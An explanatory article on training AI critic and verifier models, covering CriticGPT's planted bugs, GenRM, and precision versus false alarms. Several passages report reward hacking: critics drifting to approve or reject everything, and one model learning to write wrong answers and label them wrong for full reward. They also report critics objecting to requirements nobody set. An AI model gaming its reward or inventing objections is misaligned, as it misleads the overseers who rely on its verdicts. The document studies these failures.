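# Training critic models to find errors rather than endorse answers

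## What a critic model does, and why ordinary training lets it approve wrong answers

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes what is wrong with the answer. Developers use critics to help people review work that is long or hard to judge, to filter out bad answers, and to supply a training signal for other models. A verifier is similar, but it gives a verdict or score on whether an answer is correct, with or without a written explanation. The generator is the model that wrote the answer. Sometimes one model fills all three roles.

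*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a prompt asked for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". The generator's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a directory called "/safedir_private". A critic might wrongly endorse this code, meaning it judges that the answer has no significant flaw, by writing "The function checks the path against the safe directory and then opens the file, as requested." The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI instead gave feedback that a programmer can confirm in a minute: it pointed to the line with the check, explained that similarly named directories or symbolic links could defeat it, and recommended a safer function.

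### The training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and adjust the model to give those outputs a higher probability, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a critic, the input is a question with an answer, and the output is a critique written by a person or a stronger model. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method uses no negative examples. Because the model sees only good critiques, it never learns what is wrong with the bad ones it writes.

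Reinforcement learning fills that gap. The model writes its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from a rule, such as checking whether the critic's verdict matches an answer key. Where no rule exists, developers often use a reward model trained to predict how people would rate an output. Most set-ups also subtract a penalty if the model drifts too far from the fine-tuned model it started from.

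Two algorithms recur in work on critics. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) extends it by having the model write several outputs for the same input and scoring each against its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight critiques earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six get about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

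### Counting errors and false alarms

A missed error is a real flaw that the critic does not report, and a false alarm is a reported flaw that does not exist. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A critic that objects to a flawed answer but names an imaginary flaw both misses an error and raises a false alarm, even though its verdict is right.

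Papers in this literature use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), it means endorsing a wrong answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), it means a flaw that an AI reviewer reported in a scientific paper but that further checking showed not to exist. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also counts a correct report as a false positive if the defect was there before the experiment.

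An invented example shows why accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor way to judge a critic. The example has 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain one flaw each and 950 are sound. It assumes that any objection to a flawed answer names the real flaw.

| Critic | Flaws caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
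| Catches 90% of flaws, wrongly flags 10% of sound answers | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| Objects to everything | 50 | 950 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The critic that approves everything is useless and has the best accuracy in the table. The critic that catches 45 of the 50 flaws scores lower, and two out of three of its objections are still wrong. Ten percent sounds like a small rate of error, but it applies to 950 answers. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the share of sound answers that the critic wrongly flags and *p* for the share of answers that are flawed:

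precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If half the answers were flawed, this same critic would have a precision of 90%. Many benchmarks use this even split, so their precision figures are a poor guide to how precise a critic will be when most answers are correct.

Tests of real models show how large the difference can be. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of buggy and correct modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the buggy modules and 59% of the correct ones, so 63% of its objections fell on buggy code. If only 5% of modules had bugs and the same rates held, only 8% of its objections would. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which flagged 96.5% of the buggy modules and 1.8% of the correct ones, the share would drop from 98% to about 74%.

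The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on its denominator. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most of their systems, but they calculate them as a share of the flaws reported, so a 10% rate means a precision of 90%. The critic in the table also has a 10% rate, but as a share of sound answers, and its precision is 32%.

### Paying for approval, paying for complaint

Suppose training gives a critic 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance that an answer is flawed is *q*, objecting scores *q* on average and approving scores 1 − *q*, so the critic should object only when *q* is above one half. Early in training, it can barely tell flawed answers from sound ones, so *q* stays near the share of flawed answers in the data. If 5% are flawed, the reward unintentionally favors approving everything, which scores 0.95 per answer. A critic that catches 90% of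 flawed answers and approves 90% of sound ones would score only 0.90.

Supervised fine-tuning can produce the same habit without any reward. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems and judge each of its own steps. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. It marked 4% of its answers as wrong, when 27% were. This is plausibly because most steps in such solutions are correct, so most of the critiques it imitated were approvals.

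Reinforcement learning with a reward for right verdicts on the final answer then raised the catch rate to 42.6%. Acceptance of right answers fell to 89.8%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common errors are:

extra false alarms per extra caught error = (increase in *f* / increase in *r*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

On these averages, when 29% of answers are wrong, roughly the share in the test of the final model, each extra error caught comes with about 0.7 extra false alarms. When 5% are wrong, it comes with between five and six extra false alarms.

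Large models can have the same bias. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect high-school programs, the judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Not all models have this bias. Eleven of Mahmud's twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while their rejections of correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. Across all twelve, Mahmud counted 325 false rejections and 59 missed bugs. But *OSReward* (2026), which tested models that judge whether a computer-using agent finished its task, found that two-thirds of all wrong verdicts were approvals of incomplete work. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task and the model, so anyone who trains a critic has to measure both false approvals and false rejections.

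Whether a critic does more harm by endorsing wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on who uses its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues argue that when verdicts serve as rewards for a generator, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This is a reason to tolerate false alarms in training. But when people use the verdicts, Mahmud warns, engineers who get too many false alarms will start to ignore the warnings.

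Conversely, if every answer in the training data is flawed, a critic that always objects earns the full reward without reading the answers. A milder skew is enough to produce this habit. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on data in which about 75% of the answers were wrong, and it soon drifted toward calling everything false. GRPO makes the habit hard to break because once all the critiques in a group give the same verdict, they earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero even when the verdict is wrong.

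Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, had one model write answers and then critique them. In one experiment, they rewarded only the critiques. The model learned to write wrong answers, which is easy, and to label all of them wrong. Its verdicts earned full reward but were useless as criticism. The model could not use this shortcut when it critiqued a fixed set of answers prepared in advance, and training worked much better.

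### What a better objective needs

The training data must balance correct and wrong answers so that a critic can't score well by approving everything or rejecting everything. Yang, Guo and colleagues stopped their verifier's drift by sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues kept one correct and one wrong answer per question and reached 78.6% accuracy on critiques, compared with 74.9% with random sampling. When they left the data unbalanced and gave a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of answer, accuracy was 77.4%.

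Balanced training has a drawback that these accuracy figures do not show, because the test sets are balanced too. When the critic has no evidence either way, an answer is as likely to be flawed as correct in balanced training, but only one in twenty is flawed in the stream of 1,000 answers above. A critic that carries its training habits over to that stream will object too often. Developers can counter this by changing the size of the rewards. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.8 for correctly rejecting an answer and 0.6 for correctly approving one, which makes objecting worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.43 instead of 0.5. Swapping the two rewards moves the threshold to 0.57. The critic's behaviour shifted in the expected direction both times.

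None of this makes the critic look for the flaw. Its verdict is a choice between two options, so random guessing gets about half of a balanced set right. A critique that reaches the right verdict through a nonsensical argument is rewarded as much as one that finds the error. Yang, Guo and colleagues built their fine-tuning data by having a model write critiques with the reference solution in view and discarding those with wrong verdicts. They then checked samples of 30 of the remaining critiques by hand and found that only 77% to 80% had accurate content, though the samples are tiny.

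Mahmud's audit of stated reasons also supports this, although its average was better. In 94% of 1,309 correct detections, the reviewer named the real defect. The failures were concentrated in the weaker reviewers. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained only 41%. A reviewer that rejects most code will flag most bugs, whatever reason it gives.

Rewarding a critic for giving the right reason requires knowing where the flaw is. An answer key for a mathematics problem can show that a solution is wrong, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. One remedy is to plant errors, as McAleese and colleagues did for their critic, CriticGPT. Even when the flaw is known, a critic can list it along with several invented ones and still get credit. Preventing this requires a separate check on whether each reported flaw exists. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for mathematical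 proofs, a second model does this check.

### Where the idea came from

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques, mainly of short summaries that answered a question about a text. The models were of the GPT-3 generation, so their scores don't show what current systems can do, but the study's design is still useful.

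Researchers used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations to teach one model to write summaries, say whether a summary contained a flaw, describe the flaw, and judge whether a given critique was valid. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is the video game Minecraft. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them. The share of critiques that the summary's author considered valid barely changed, from 73% to 71%.

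Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the model could describe the flaws it could detect. They compared two ways of picking the better of two sampled answers. One used the model's own score for whether an answer was flawed, and the other used a human's rating of how severe the flaw in the model's critique was. If the score picks better answers, the model can detect some flaws that it does not describe in its critiques. This was the result for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but the critiques picked better answers for six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, the gap did not shrink as the models got larger.

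Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the model recognised the style of particular human writers and guessed that some of them make more mistakes, rather than because it was holding back a criticism. A verdict based on such a cue can be right even if the model has found no flaw to report, and rewarding right verdicts would still strengthen the model's reliance on the cue. They did not test this because they used no reinforcement learning. They say this also made their model unlikely to write any critique that a human labeler would not have written.

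## CriticGPT: rewarding critiques that catch planted bugs

OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024. It was the first large project to train a critic by reinforcement learning on the kind of requests people send to a chatbot. Models have improved so much since then that its scores are out of date, but later projects faced the same trade-off its developers measured between catching bugs and raising false alarms.

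OpenAI trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model trained on contractors' comparisons of ChatGPT's answers. If the contractors overlook a bug, this process rewards buggy code. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for contractors to spot as the model improved. OpenAI built CriticGPT, itself a GPT-4 model, to point out these mistakes.

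### Planting the bugs

Almost all the material came from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and discarded everything except the largest block of code. They then paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, a step they call tampering. In one case, the request was for a function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's code created *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor replaced it with an expression that repeats a single list *n* times. The new code looks equivalent, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

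Contractors also had to check that each bug was hard to find. They ran an existing critic on the tampered code three times, and the critic had to miss the bug at least once. This is a mild filter, because a bug that the critic catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³), and one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested many of the bugs against an early CriticGPT instead of ChatGPT.

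### From rankings to a reward

After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others.

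A reward model learned to predict these overall rankings, and PPO then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Catching the planted bug therefore affected the reward only through the rankings, in which each contractor judged how much to weigh it against an invented bug.

The contractors knew where the planted bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it, but they had to investigate any other complaint to tell whether it was real. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a critique named the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

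Without planted bugs, the contractors would have had less information for judging critiques. They might have preferred a critique for its style, accepted an obscure claim they couldn't check, or missed what a critique had left out. Many of ChatGPT's answers also had no severe flaw, so a critic would have learned little from them about finding one. Agreement about which of two critiques was better was low for ordinary answers with poor ratings, and higher when the answer had a planted bug with a description.

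To test how much this mattered, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the contractors' disagreements produced a worse reward model. However, GPT-4 scored the critics instead of human raters, and the test covered only one compute budget. A larger set of comparisons on unmodified code might have made up for some of the disagreement.

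McAleese and colleagues also used the planted bugs to test for the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found between detecting flaws and describing them. They trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that tampering left no obvious traces, and larger ones did better. But on the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out a model's knowledge.

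### Choosing how many problems to report

A critic trained this way writes fairly short critiques. To get longer ones without too many invented problems, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). It relies on the format of the critiques, which consist of "highlights", quoted pieces of the answer that each come with a comment. The search runs for four rounds:

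1. The program starts a critique with the symbol that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote some of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from both, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight, and opens another highlight. The critic writes four continuations of each, which makes eight.
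4. The program again keeps the two with the best reward-model scores and repeats the process for two more rounds.
5. The program pools the candidates from all four rounds (4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28) and picks the one with the highest total.

The total in the last step is:

total = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a number that the developers set. In a hypothetical example, some code contains three bugs, and the search has produced three critiques worth considering.

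| Critique | Highlights | Real bugs | False alarms | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 3.0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

With a modifier of 0.1, the program picks the short critique A. Above 0.25, it picks B, which catches one more bug and adds one false alarm. Above 0.4, it picks C, which also catches one more bug but adds two false alarms. Every highlight earns the same bonus, whether the problem is real or not, so only the reward model's score can penalize invented problems.

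McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which gave critiques with about two, three, four and five highlights on average. Most of their results for CriticGPT use the setting that averaged about four. This method lets developers change the balance between caught bugs and false alarms without retraining the critic.

As a side effect, a critic that uses FSBS can't simply endorse an answer, because every candidate starts with a forced highlight. This does no harm when the code has a bug, but on sound code the critic still has to criticize something.

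### Caught bugs and false alarms

The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of code with known bugs. One set had planted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other had natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had clearly described when giving the answer a low score.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, caught many more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular software libraries, and then because the bugs were difficult.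 Some of the models' lead therefore came from making more comments, which also produces more false alarms.

By extrapolating from models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that a model without CriticGPT's critique training would need about 30 times as much compute in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to catch as many planted bugs. The estimate is rough and covers only the type of bug that CriticGPT was trained to find.

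The lead was smaller on natural bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. Part of the drop from over 80% may be because human reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques more often on natural bugs, which were easier to spot.

Without FSBS, CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to a more cautious critic and partly to the smaller amount of compute they used to fine-tune it. They also report that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so its caution came from omitting these errors as well as from checking claims more carefully.

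Still, the planted bugs were better training data than ordinary chatbot comparisons. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with about as much data and compute as CriticGPT. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without FSBS had higher precision and recall than this version.

FSBS then made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but also led to more spurious claims. Both effects grew as the researchers increased the length modifier. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT had a better tradeoff between the two than ChatGPT, even when ChatGPT used the same search and reward model. But the researchers could not say which tradeoff was best. To find out, they would have had to collect a new set of human ratings with each setting and train a chatbot on each set, which was too expensive.

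These results don't show how many false alarms came with each extra bug caught. The contractors rated whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or fake problem, so a critique with one counted the same as one with five. Because every answer in both test sets had a known bug, the tests also don't show how often CriticGPT would report problems in correct code. Its training data would have done little to discourage this, since most of the code in it had a bug too.

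The published samples show what false alarms can look like. In the full critique of the "/safedir" function from the previous section, CriticGPT found the real security flaw but also objected that the code opens files only for reading and ignores "potential use-cases needing write", although nobody had asked for a function that writes to files. Newer models make similar mistakes. Mahmud read through the cases in which models had rejected correct hardware modules and found three recurring causes, one of which was that models applied a requirement the specification did not contain.

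### People working with the critic

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help human raters, so the researchers also tested people working with the critic. Contractors received a form pre-filled with the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments and often kept others unchanged, but seldom added their own.

With CriticGPT's help, contractors wrote much more comprehensive critiques than they did alone. These human-CriticGPT teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. People working without the critic still reported the fewest. The teams achieved a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and spurious claims than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of the length modifier. People seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which is useful if they would otherwise end up in the training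 data.

Overall, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons, slightly less than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count CriticGPT as a case in which the AI beat individual people but the team did not beat the AI. That is fair for comprehensiveness and overall preference, but it leaves out the teams' reduction in false alarms.

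Their own experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that the form of the help matters. They asked people to check the factual accuracy of a chatbot's sentences with help from an AI fact-checker. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence, but not when they saw only its search results and quotations from sources. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving people this evidence for the rest brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

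CriticGPT's comments are closer to the kind of help that caused over-reliance, because each is a conclusion already filled in on the reviewer's form. Contractors could test a claim about code by running it, and they deleted many comments, but OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems a model had invented.

### Searching for errors in "flawless" answers

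McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on tasks unlike those it was trained on. They took many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. CriticGPT, without FSBS, wrote one critique of each answer. Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

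The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in a separate exercise, with no mention of such selection. The critic may have flagged answers that were worse to begin with, in which case an unassisted reviewer would also have found more problems in them. The two figures therefore don't establish that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors.

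The researchers did not report what share of the flagged answers an unassisted reviewer would have rated poorly. If it were 15%, the critic's choice of answers would account for the rise from 6% to 15%, and reading the critique for the rise from 15% to 24%. If it were 24%, the text of the critiques would have added nothing, although the critic would still have been good at choosing which answers to check again.

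The reviewers may also have been wrong. They had read a critique that told them what was wrong, often on subjects where they couldn't run a test. It may have helped some of them find a real error they would have missed, and led others to accept a plausible but mistaken complaint. The experiments by Jain and colleagues are a reason to take this possibility seriously. The 6% figure has a similar problem, since two contractors can disagree about an answer without either having overlooked anything.

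A cleaner experiment would take the flagged answers, give reviewers the critique for a random half of them, and have experts determine which reported problems were real. It would also include some answers that CriticGPT had not flagged, which are needed to estimate how many errors it missed.

Using the critic this way means checking many answers that have no serious problem. In the test, the reviewer confirmed a serious problem in about one in four flagged answers. Some of the others may have had small but real flaws, so the rate of false alarms may be lower than three in four. This ratio is unsurprising because the answers had already passed one review, so few of them should have had serious errors. The researchers could improve it by starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest, which raised the chance of finding a problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

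The result is encouraging despite these reservations. A critic trained mostly on short Python programs with planted bugs led people to hundreds of apparent errors in answers that a contractor had approved. Most of those answers were not code, so the critic had learned more than a list of programming mistakes. How well it worked outside code is much less certain, because nobody measured its recall there.

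### Planted and natural errors

McAleese and colleagues consider the difference between planted and natural bugs a key weakness of their approach. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural bugs in their test set were easier partly because the researchers had included only ones that a person had already caught. Neither set therefore covered the natural bugs that people overlook, where a critic would help most.

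A smaller experiment was the study's most direct test of whether critiques help people choose a right answer over a convincing wrong one. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt hard programming competition problems many times, and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. However, the critic was an early version without FSBS and wrote only one critique per solution, while ChatGPT had needed a large number of attempts to produce suitable pairs. A critic with more compute might have done better.

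More recent work confirms that planted bugs can overstate how well a critic finds real ones. Mahmud tested twelve reviewing models on two kinds of bug in the same 42 hardware designs. Language models had made the real bugs when they tried to write the designs, and a program had made the artificial ones by changing a single operator in correct code. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, and they rejected almost the same share of correct modules in both tests (22% and 21%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to see, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Contractors who try to get a bug past a critic should produce subtler errors than a changed operator, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem for CriticGPT.

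The source of the bugs also matters for training. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to existing software and collected the cases where they accidentally broke something. A model trained to fix these accidental bugs performed 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many training examples. That model repaired code rather than writing critiques, but the result suggests that accidental errors are worth collecting for critics too. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead.

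The code in the study was also short. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and at least 95% were under about 660. The critic could not look through a project with several files, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. They also say that the critic's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was still "quite high", though lower than ChatGPT's.

The critic is meant to help train better chatbots, but "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" never compares chatbots trained with and without its help. The paper assumes that if contractors catch more bugs, their ratings will improve, and a chatbot trained on those ratings will write better code. It notes that this assumption could fail if critics introduce biases of their own. Human mistakes that vary from person to person partly cancel out in a large set of ratings, but if many contractors accept the same false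 complaint from the same critic, the chatbot will learn to avoid code that had nothing wrong with it.

In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. By the end of 2025 it had a different reviewer for everyday programming work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

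## Generative verifiers: training a model to reason before it judges an answer

CriticGPT needed contractors to plant bugs and rank critiques. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can check whether a solution is right, so labels for training a verifier cost almost nothing. But the usual verifier trained on such labels returned only a single number, which didn't show where the error was. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier called GenRM to write out its check before judging the answer.

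### From a number to a word

The older design is a classifier. Developers fine-tune a language model to read a problem with a solution and output one number, *z*, which a fixed function turns into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The training penalty is −log(score) for a correct solution and −log(1 − score) for a wrong one. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. People mainly use such a verifier for best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions to a problem and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

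A classifier scores a solution without writing out any reasoning. In one test problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution mistakenly used $10 as the full price of the pair, which came to $8 after the discount. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM wrote that the pair should cost $16 and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

In its simplest form, GenRM writes no reasoning. Its input is the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to continue with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of one word:

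score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

Using the probability instead of the word itself makes it possible to rank several solutions that would all get a "Yes".

Since the verdict is now ordinary text, the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues added the two fine-tuning losses:

loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions

They set λ to 1/4 for word problems and 1/3 for string puzzles. Training the verifier to imitate correct solutions improved it on every task, but training on too many of them made it worse.

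### Reasoning first, then averaging

The version that caught Tim's mistake, GenRM-CoT, writes a step-by-step check, or rationale, before it answers "Yes" or "No". CoT stands for chain of thought. The probability of "Yes" now depends on what the rationale contains, and two rationales for the same solution can disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled *K* of them and averaged:

score = (1/*K*) × sum of P("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale *i*) over the *K* rationales

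They used 32 rationales and called the method majority voting, though it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. Here is an invented example with four:

| Solution | Rationale 1 | Rationale 2 | Rationale 3 | Rationale 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| B (right) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| C (wrong, subtle error) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

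With only the first rationale, the program would pick A, because that rationale missed A's error. Averaging corrects this, but it leaves B and C almost level. One rationale invented a flaw in B and one found the real flaw in C, and in each case the other rationales outweigh it. Requiring every rationale to approve a solution would exclude C, but it would also exclude B.

### Where the rationales came from

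For the string puzzles, a program wrote correct rationales. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every rationale with a correct verdict often leaves poor ones, since a guess is right half the time. So they gave Gemini a second solution that reached the correct answer and told it to use that one to find any wrong step. The verifier's training input did not include this reference solution, so the verifier had to learn to judge solutions without it.

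The researchers then kept a rationale only if its verdict agreed with the program that checked final answers. They also dropped every solution for which half or more of the rationales disagreed with that program, because the program can fail to recognise a right answer and it passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The final training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Adding the reference solution clearly improved the verifier, and so did training on several rationales per solution.

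Neither filter checks the rationale, so errors in it can remain. Yang, Guo and colleagues found such errors in about a fifth of the critiques they examined by hand.

### What GenRM gained

The verifiers were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the generators were Gemma 2B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Current models solve nearly all grade-school problems at the first attempt, so the scores are outdated, but the comparison between methods is still relevant.

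On GSM8K, using GenRM-CoT to select answers raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The string puzzles asked models to sort words or join their last letters. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words, and the test used lists of five or six. The average score on the test rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised the score from 28% to 44.6%.

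On these tasks, GenRM-CoT also beat two methods that need no trained verifier: prompting Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge answers, and taking the most common answer. The first result is notable because Gemini was more capable than the Gemma verifiers.

These gains are large partly because the starting point is a generator with no verifier at all. A comparison with the classifier is more informative. These are the results on mathematics exams from the MMLU benchmark, again for verifiers trained only on grade-school problems:

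| Exam | Generator alone | With classifier | With GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any verifier. The written reasoning adds between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder exams. It also matters more than the change of format, because GenRM without a rationale only matched the classifier or did slightly better.

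On MATH, GenRM-CoT needed about five solutions per problem to match the classifier's performance with 32. That comparison leaves out the compute used for checking. With 32 rationales per solution, ranking five solutions means generating 160 rationales, while the classifier generates none. A developer may not need that many, however, since a single rationale per solution was enough to beat the classifier on college mathematics.

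Best-of-N results also can't show how many false alarms a verifier raises, because they depend only on how it ranks the solutions. A verifier that gave every wrong solution 0.98 and every right one 0.99 would always choose correctly while endorsing every solution. Zhang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the verdicts, but that figure combines missed errors with false alarms.

### Step labels from a proof checker

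Final answers can't label a proof, because the theorem already states the conclusion and any attempt can end with it. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, got their labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. They published the work in October 2026. Their method has three steps:

1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in ordinary prose, with a matching line of Lean code for each step. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in.
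2. Lean checks the code. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. Another model decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code, and the researchers drop proofs of the second kind. In one of these, the mathematics was sound but the code named a library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept.

This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation. The labels are less exact than the use of a proof checker suggests, because step 3 depends on a model's judgment. A separate model audited the flagged steps. It judged 103 of 120 steps sound in the error classes that the researchers removed, which supports removing them. But it also judged 26 of 60 steps sound in the two most common classes of mathematical error, which stayed in the data. If the audit is right, training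 sometimes rewards the verifier for flagging a sound step.

The verifier itself is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. It never sees any Lean code. It reads a theorem and a numbered proof, reasons in writing, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 if the verdict is right

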